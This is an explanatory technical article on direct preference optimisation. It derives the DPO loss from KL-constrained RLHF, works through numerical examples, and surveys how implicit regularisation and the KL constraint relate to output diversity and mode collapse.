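# Implicit regularisation in direct preference optimisation and its effect on output diversity

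## Background: preference pairs, reference models and measures of diversity

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. For each prompt in the training data, someone has marked one of two responses as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used in training ChatGPT.

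RLHF includes an explicit penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model, a frozen earlier version of itself. DPO has no separate penalty term, but its loss contains the reference model and is derived from the penalised RLHF objective, so researchers speak of implicit regularisation. Regularisation means anything that restrains a model from fitting its training data too freely. Models also tend to give less varied answers after preference training. Researchers disagree about whether the implicit penalty slows this decline in variety, causes it or has little to do with it, and the disagreement depends on how one defines the penalty and variety.

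### From imitation to comparison

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

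A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18, the product of the three. Long responses have tiny probabilities. For example, 200 tokens at 0.8 each give about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. The methods below therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and ratios between two models' probabilities for the same response.

A newly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example responses, raising their probability by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for its summarisation task.

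Imitation requires someone to produce good responses, which is expensive. The usual reason for collecting preferences after SFT is that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one. Another reason is that a model that imitates its data perfectly reproduces everything in the data at the rate at which it occurs. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a developer may want the model to know about but not to assert in half of its answers. Preference training is therefore meant to narrow the model's outputs to some extent, so a fall in a diversity score does not by itself prove damage.

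A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. In the standard recipe the SFT model generates both and human labellers pick between them. To learn from such picks one needs a rule that connects them to some underlying quality, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

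$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one response has reward 2 and the other reward 1, labellers prefer the first with probability 0.73. A gap of 2 between the rewards gives 0.88, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The formula also gives the same probability whether 73 labellers in 100 firmly prefer the first response or a single labeller picks it 73 times in 100.

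RLHF uses this model in two stages after SFT. In the first, developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. A reward model that puts the chosen response one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair, and one that puts it a point behind incurs 1.31. In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

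$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and KL is a measure of how far the trained model has moved from it. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues give two grounds for the penalty, or KL constraint. It keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains diversity by preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer. DPO merges the two stages into one classification loss on the pairs.

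### Entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a model $\pi$ and a fixed prompt it is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The entropy is zero when one response is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ responses are equally likely. Its exponential is easier to interpret because it can be read as a number of responses. It equals $n$ when $n$ responses are equally likely and is smaller when the distribution over them is uneven.

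Cross-entropy involves two distributions. It takes the average over one of them of the negative log-probability under the other:

$$H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

This quantity is small when the trained model produces responses that the reference model considers likely. The KL divergence from the RLHF objective is the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

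The step needs only that the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Since the average runs over the trained model's own outputs, this direction has the name reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the roles and averages over the reference model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

In this example, a prompt has only three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table compares four possible trained models with the reference model, using natural logarithms.

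| Trained model's probabilities | Cross-entropy to reference | Own entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (unchanged) | 1.030 | 1.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.639 | 0.197 | 0.233 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | infinite |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.169 | 1.099 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

In the second row, the model has shifted probability towards the first response. Its cross-entropy to the reference has fallen because it now mostly produces what was already most likely under the reference model. Its entropy has fallen further, from the equivalent of 2.8 equally likely responses to 1.9. The difference between the two columns is the penalty, 0.197.

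Minimising cross-entropy alone would put all of the model's probability on the reference model's most likely response, as in the third row, but the entropy term penalises that concentration. Substituting the identity into the RLHF objective shows that the constraint adds two terms to the expected reward: $\beta$ times the model's entropy, and $\beta$ times the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the model's outputs. The objective does not reward diversity in itself, since the uniform model in the last row is more varied than the reference model but still incurs a penalty for differing from it.

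Forward KL also splits into a cross-entropy term and an entropy term, but the entropy is that of the reference model, which training cannot change. Ordinary SFT has the same structure, with the training examples in place of the reference model.

In the third row, the trained model has dropped two of the three responses. Its reverse KL is finite because the average covers only responses the model still produces. Its forward KL is infinite because the reference model produces the dropped responses, while the trained model gives them zero probability. This is why reverse KL is usually described as seeking one mode, meaning one peak or kind of output, and forward KL as covering them all. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, accordingly call DPO's reverse-KL objective "mode-seeking by construction". Whether this description holds for preference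 training is contested.

### How researchers measure output diversity

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute its entropy by summing over all of them. One can compute the entropy of the next token directly, but *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes this kind of diversity from that of the generated outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Most studies therefore sample a batch of responses and compare them with one another.

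The simplest comparison measures diversity of wording by counting distinct n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so a plain ratio of distinct to total n-grams favours short outputs. Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both correct for this by using expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams. This measure divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws of the same length, and averages the results over sequences of one to five tokens.

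To measure diversity in meaning, both groups use Sentence-BERT, a network that converts each response into a vector (an embedding) so that responses with similar content lie close together. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, so it is near 0 when all the responses have the same content.

A third measure captures logical disagreement between responses. It uses a natural language inference classifier, which estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In Karouzos and colleagues' version, a score near 0 means the responses entail one another, 1 means they are logically neutral, and anything above 1 means they contradict one another on balance.

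The Vendi score comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, who borrowed it from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy over species serves as an effective number of species. For $n$ responses one builds the $n \times n$ matrix of pairwise similarities, divides it by $n$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are non-negative and sum to one, so they behave like probabilities, and

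$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score ranges from 1, when all responses are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, classifies it as one based on the distribution of the whole set.

Average pairwise distance becomes less sensitive as a set of responses grows more varied, as Friedman and Dieng point out. If sixteen responses fall into equal groups, identical within a group and wholly dissimilar across groups, the average distance is 0.53 for two groups, 0.80 for four and 0.93 for eight, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. The Vendi score is lower when groups are uneven, so ninety copies of one response and ten of another give 1.38. When a study computes both measures from the same embeddings, agreement between them is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos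 and colleagues note of their own results. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the Vendi score with a quality measure, because sixteen unrelated pieces of nonsense would score close to the maximum.

All these scores depend on which responses go into the batch. Kirk and colleagues sample sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the average score over the 500 sets of sixteen. Across-input diversity is the score of a single set containing the first response to each prompt. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt would have zero per-input diversity but could still have high across-input diversity. Across-input diversity can also be low when a model varies its answers to each prompt, if everything it writes has the same tone and layout. In their experiments, RLHF reduced per-input diversity substantially compared with SFT. It reduced across-input diversity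 less, and only on some measures. The KL constraint most directly affects per-input diversity, since it compares two distributions over responses to the same prompt.

Diversity scores also depend on sampling settings such as temperature. A higher temperature flattens the token probabilities when the model generates text, which makes the samples more varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens. Scores can therefore be compared between models within either study, but not across the two studies.

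Diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. Karouzos and colleagues compared successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the weights from every training stage. On a story-writing task, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the final version trained to reason before answering, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model used a wider range of phrases but wrote more similar stories, so n-gram scores alone would have shown only a gain in diversity.

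Variety of viewpoint is harder to measure than variety of wording. Sixteen answers on whether voting should be compulsory might all favour it in different words, or might split evenly while sharing most of their vocabulary. Karouzos and colleagues call the presence of different perspectives or stances representational diversity, and acknowledge that their scores can detect a narrowing but cannot identify which perspectives were lost. Even the contradiction score is ambiguous. When their reasoning model's answers to value-laden questions contradicted one another, they could not tell whether the answers reflected several stances or were just incoherent.

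### Accuracy over one sample and over many

For mathematics and programming there is a more practical test of variety, because a checker can say whether an answer is correct. The measure pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging over problems

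$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers among ten samples, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.78. Treating 0.2 as the true success rate and computing $1 - 0.8^5$ gives 0.67 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

Pass@k depends on diversity because repeated attempts help only if they differ. For example, if one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 0.5 and the second scores above 0.99. Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature for one of their code models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, which they attributed to the greater diversity of samples at the higher temperature.

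*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats a fall in pass@k for $k$ above 1 as a loss of diversity, and also counts the different answers to each question. This count is useful because pass@k depends on skill as well as diversity, so a model that has learned to solve more problems can raise its pass@k while its answers become more alike.

A high pass@k is directly useful only when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a set of unit tests for a program. Without a checker, one can take a majority vote, returning the most common answer among the samples. If the correct answer has probability 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each, a vote over many samples will nearly always return the correct one, even though a single attempt is wrong 60% of the time. But if the correct answer has probability 0.45 and a single wrong answer has 0.55, taking more samples makes the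 vote more likely to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting reduced the accuracy of every model they tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

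## How DPO turns constrained reinforcement learning into classification

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model, has a closed-form solution that gives the best model for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this solution to find a reward for which a given model is the best one. Substituting that reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss.

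### The model that maximises the objective

It is enough to consider one prompt at a time, provided that the model can set its distribution for each prompt independently. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Both sums run over the same responses with the same weights $\pi(y)$, so they combine into one. Since $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

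$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Its actual sum is a constant known as the partition function, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, and dividing by $Z$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

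The denominator above is therefore $Z\pi^*(y)$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the KL term depends on the model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser.

The best model multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The reference model from the previous section has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the middle response has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, the best model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13 with $\beta = 1$, and 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07 with $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the middle response has a probability of 0.9999. The first and last responses have the same reward, so in all three cases the first stays 2.5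 times as likely as the last, as it was under the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work. It had been hard to use directly because $Z$ sums over every possible response, and even estimating that sum takes a lot of computation.

### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal model:

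$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 0.584 for the middle response and −0.416 for the other two. Adding $\log Z = 0.416$ to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

The troublesome $Z$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel:

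$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

This equation predicts human choices from two language models alone. The optimal model is unknown, so DPO puts the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Maximising that probability means minimising the average negative logarithm, which is the DPO loss:

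$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. The DPO loss is then $-\log \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l))$. This is the same loss used to fit a reward model in RLHF, except that the reward is computed from the ratio of two language models' probabilities.

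That is also why people call DPO classification. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label by passing a score through the logistic function, and its loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting a reward model to preference pairs is ordinary logistic regression, and that DPO is the same kind of problem with sums of token log-probabilities as the rewards. Regrouping the terms makes the score easier to read:

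$$\text{margin} = \beta \Big[ \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big) \Big]$$

The first bracket is the trained model's gap between the two responses, and the second is the reference model's gap. DPO scores a pair by how much the gap has grown. In textbook logistic regression the score is a linear function of the weights, but here a neural network computes it, so the loss may have more than one local minimum.

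Computing the loss for a preference pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

### One pair worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The trained model is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$.

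The table sets this pair beside some variations. The last column is the weight that the pair receives in the gradient.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | $\beta$ | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
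| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −10 | −15 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Large changes in probability have moved the modelled preference only from 0.50 to 0.62, because a $\beta$ of 0.1 shrinks every log-ratio tenfold. The two log-ratios would have to differ by 22 to reach a preference of 0.9, whereas with a $\beta$ of 0.5 they would have to differ by only 4.4. A small $\beta$ thus permits large departures from the reference model in DPO, as in RLHF, but in DPO this is because the same modelled preference requires a wider gap between the log-ratios.

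In the last row, both responses are far less likely than under the reference model, yet the loss is the same as in the second row because it depends on the difference between the log-ratios, not on either one separately.

### What one training step does

Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin itself depends on the weights only through the trained model's two log-probabilities, since the reference model is frozen. Multiplying the two derivatives gives the gradient:

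$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

The difference of two gradients at the end of the expression sets the direction of the step, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both log-probabilities depend on the same weights, so a step can widen the gap between them while lowering both.

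The logistic function in front weights each pair by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order, which is one minus the modelled preference. This weight is 0.38 for the worked pair. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order has a weight above 0.5, while a pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.007 and barely affects training. The factor $\beta$ multiplies every pair's contribution equally, so the overall multiplier for the worked pair is 0.038.

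The reference model affects only the weight of the step, not its direction, because the margin measures how much the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses has grown relative to the reference model. Two runs with the same trained model but different reference models would push each pair in the same direction, with different force.

Rafailov and colleagues regard the weighting as essential. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On the summarisation task, unlikelihood training produced strings of one repeated word, which they attributed to minimising the likelihood of rejected responses without constraint. But the comparison removes both the weight and the reference model, so it can't show which of them prevents the repetition.

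### No class of reward functions is lost

Replacing a free-standing reward model with a ratio of language models does not rule out any preferences, according to Theorem 1 in the DPO paper. The theorem starts from the fact that preference data identify rewards only up to shifts that depend on the prompt, as stated in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal model under the KL constraint, because a shift multiplies every $\exp(r/\beta)$ for a given prompt by the same factor, which normalisation removes.

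Theorem 1 states that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and $\beta$ is positive, then every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some model $\pi$. To prove this, we subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays within the class, and by the rearranged solution it equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the optimal model. In the three-response example, the subtraction turns the rewards 0, 1 and 0 into −0.416, 0.584 and −0.416.

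Each class contains only one such reward, as the paper also shows. If two of them differed by a shift $f(x)$, their models' probabilities would differ by a factor of $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ on every response. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so the factor must be 1 and the shift 0.

The "some model" in the theorem can be any probability distribution, including ones that a particular network cannot produce. The theorem also places no limit on how far training moves the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that a DPO-trained model is the KL-constrained optimum of its own implicit reward, which exists only after training. Substituting $\hat r_\theta$ into the formula for the optimum confirms this, because the exponential cancels the logarithm, $Z$ equals 1, and the result is $\pi_\theta$. But the same check succeeds for any model with positive probabilities, including one that puts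 nearly all its probability on a single answer. Saying that DPO solves the constrained problem is therefore informative only if the implicit reward matches the reward behind the labels.

### What equivalence with RLHF requires

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that RLHF and DPO both reach the highest possible value of the constrained objective if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model can represent the true reward, the language model can represent the true optimum, and both methods optimise exactly with infinite data. They can still take different routes to that value and converge at different speeds.

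The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single reward underlies all the labels. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, observe that this excludes intransitive preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Swamy and colleagues add that the assumption is not reasonable when the labels come from many raters, as they must at scale. RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model makes the same assumption, so the assumption's failure is no reason to expect DPO and RLHF to differ.

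The first step of the derivation maximised over all distributions, which assumes that the model can represent the optimum. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call this the assumption of a tabular model, one with a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. No real network comes close to this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ responses of just ten tokens. Gopalan and colleagues show that, among the implicit rewards the network can express, DPO in general finds the one with the smallest total KL divergence between true and modelled preference probabilities, where each pair of responses counts as often as it occurs in the data. If the network can express the true reward, the fit is exact and the model is the RLHF optimum. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the developers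 collected.

The data must also cover every response that matters. If the comparisons in the running example include only the first two responses, and $\beta = 1$, minimising the loss makes the second 1.63 times as likely as the first but leaves the probability of the third undetermined. The true optimum of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13 attains the minimum loss, but so does a model with probabilities 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that even with infinitely many comparisons, DPO's solution can be arbitrary on responses outside the data.

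Song and colleagues turn this into a formal condition, global coverage. When the reference model generates the pairs, the condition requires a constant $C$ such that no model under consideration makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. They prove that DPO needs this condition to guarantee good performance, and that with it the shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C$ times the square root of the error in the implicit reward. A language model gives every token some probability, so a finite $C$ exists, but it can be enormous. The 200-token response in the previous section had a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, so a model that always produced it would need a $C$ of at least $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, which makes the guarantee worthless in practice. Song and colleagues trace the common belief in equivalence to a much stronger assumption,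 that the implicit reward is accurate on every response, whereas supervised learning can only make it accurate on average over the data.

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent for any amount of data and any coverage. This is compatible with the previous point because their theorem compares the two methods on the same dataset, not with the best model under the true reward. Any part of the reward that the data don't determine is undetermined for both methods. The theorem assumes that the reward model and the language model cover the same set of reward functions, that the network can represent the best solution to the DPO loss, and that optimisation is exact. Song and colleagues find an advantage for RLHF because they assume that its reward model has bounded outputs, which clipping and normalisation ensure in practice. DPO's log-ratio has no natural bound, so the two methods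 search different sets of rewards.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum also gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the chosen response is longer. If each token has probability 0.8 under the reference model, a chosen response of 200 tokens has a log-probability about 22 lower than a rejected response of 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 narrows the gap by 10, so the chosen response is still 12 behind at the optimum. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods then pursue different objectives, but the derivation does not support this. The substitution into Bradley–Terry is an identity whichever response the optimum favours, and with enough data the DPO loss reaches its minimum at the same gap. Their example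 does show that the loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability, which matters in practice.

### Where the implicit constraint acts

The implicit constraint is easiest to understand by comparison with RLHF. During reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and the usual implementation subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from each response's reward. If the model drifts towards responses that are improbable under the reference model, those responses appear in its own samples and their reward is reduced.

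DPO generates no text during training and computes no KL divergence. Song and colleagues stress that measuring reverse KL would require samples from the trained model. The DPO loss instead contains log-ratios for two fixed responses per prompt, which may have come from another model, so the regularisation is "only enforced under the data distribution", as they put it. Because the source of the pairs matters, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated them as the reference. Where that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses to bring the reference distribution closer to the data.

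For responses in the dataset, disagreement among the labels limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. Take a pair in which the chosen response has a reward advantage of 1, so that labellers prefer it 73% of the time. If the data contain many labels for this pair in that proportion, the average loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the margin is exactly 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, that means a difference of 10 between the log-ratios. Raising the difference to 30 would increase the average loss to 0.86, because the 27% of labels that favour the other response would each add a large loss. The loss is therefore lowest at a finite distance from the reference model, and $\beta$ scales that distance.

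When a pair has only one label, no opposing label limits the margin, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Only the end of training, or other pairs that pull the shared weights in a different direction, can then limit the margin. This makes the equivalence results hard to apply to finite datasets, because they assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss. If a network can put every pair in the labelled order with ever larger margins, the loss has no minimum at any finite margin.

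### Bias from the optimiser

The older meaning of "implicit regularisation" in machine learning applies to that situation. When many sets of weights fit the data equally well, the training algorithm still ends up at some and not others, even with no penalty in the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) analyses the standard case, logistic regression on data that a linear rule can classify perfectly. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that puts the closest example as far as possible from the decision boundary. In the paper's experiments, momentum and random sampling of the data did not change this outcome, but Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately, did not converge to the same solution.

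*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this result to DPO. It approximates each pair's margin as a linear function of the change in the weights from their starting values, which makes DPO a true linear logistic regression. The features of a pair are $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. If some change in the weights ranks every pair correctly, the direction of the update converges to the maximum-margin direction.

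This bias has a different source from the KL constraint and may not necessarily respond to the same controls. In the linear approximation, $\beta$ multiplies the features of every pair equally, so changing it alters the speed of training but not the limiting direction. This result describes continuous gradient descent on a linearised model, so it should not be applied directly to real training runs. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which like Adam adapts its step sizes, and the 2017 analysis gives no reason to expect the same limit from such methods. How close a DPO-trained model stays to its reference model may therefore depend partly on the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps, none of which appear in the derivation.

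## The view that the constraint preserves variety

Rafailov and colleagues state that the KL constraint maintains diversity and prevents mode collapse, the concentration of nearly all probability on one or a few kinds of output, but they give no measurements to support this. The case is mainly a mathematical comparison between the best model under the constrained objective and the best model under reward alone. Comparing the constrained model with the SFT model is a harder test, because a model can keep more variety than unconstrained training would leave and still lose most of what the SFT model had.

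### The best model with and without the penalty

Without the penalty, RLHF maximises the expected reward $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$. This is a weighted average, which is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. The best model therefore gives the highest-reward response every time. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them is equally good, including giving all of it to one.

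In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress that maximising reward would still lead to a single response even if training explored every possible response and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite earlier reports that output became less fluent and more repetitive after reward maximisation, in tasks from translation to code generation.

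With the penalty, every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, because the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the formula for the optimum is never zero. This holds even though the reverse KL penalty for dropping a response altogether is finite, because the slope of the penalty is infinite at zero probability. Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ back to a dropped response improves the penalty term by roughly $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon)$ per unit of probability moved. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, this exceeds any difference in reward, so restoring some probability always improves the objective.

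How much probability each response retains is a separate question. Suppose the three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. The last column of the table gives the exponential of the entropy.

| Model | Probabilities | Equivalent number of equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 3.0 |
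| Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 2.7 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.0001, 0.01, 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Optimum, no penalty | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

With $\beta = 1$ the optimum is more even than the reference model, because the least likely response has the highest reward, so the effects of the reward and the reference model nearly balance. If the rewards were reversed to 1, 0.5 and 0, the same $\beta$ would give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, equivalent to 2.3 equally likely responses.

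With $\beta = 0.1$ the first response still has a positive probability, but it would appear about once in 9,000 samples. A batch of sixteen samples would contain only the third response 85% of the time. The penalty does little to discourage complete collapse, since the objective is 0.840 at the optimum and 0.839 for a model that always gives the third response. With $\beta = 1$ the corresponding values are 0.43 and −0.61.

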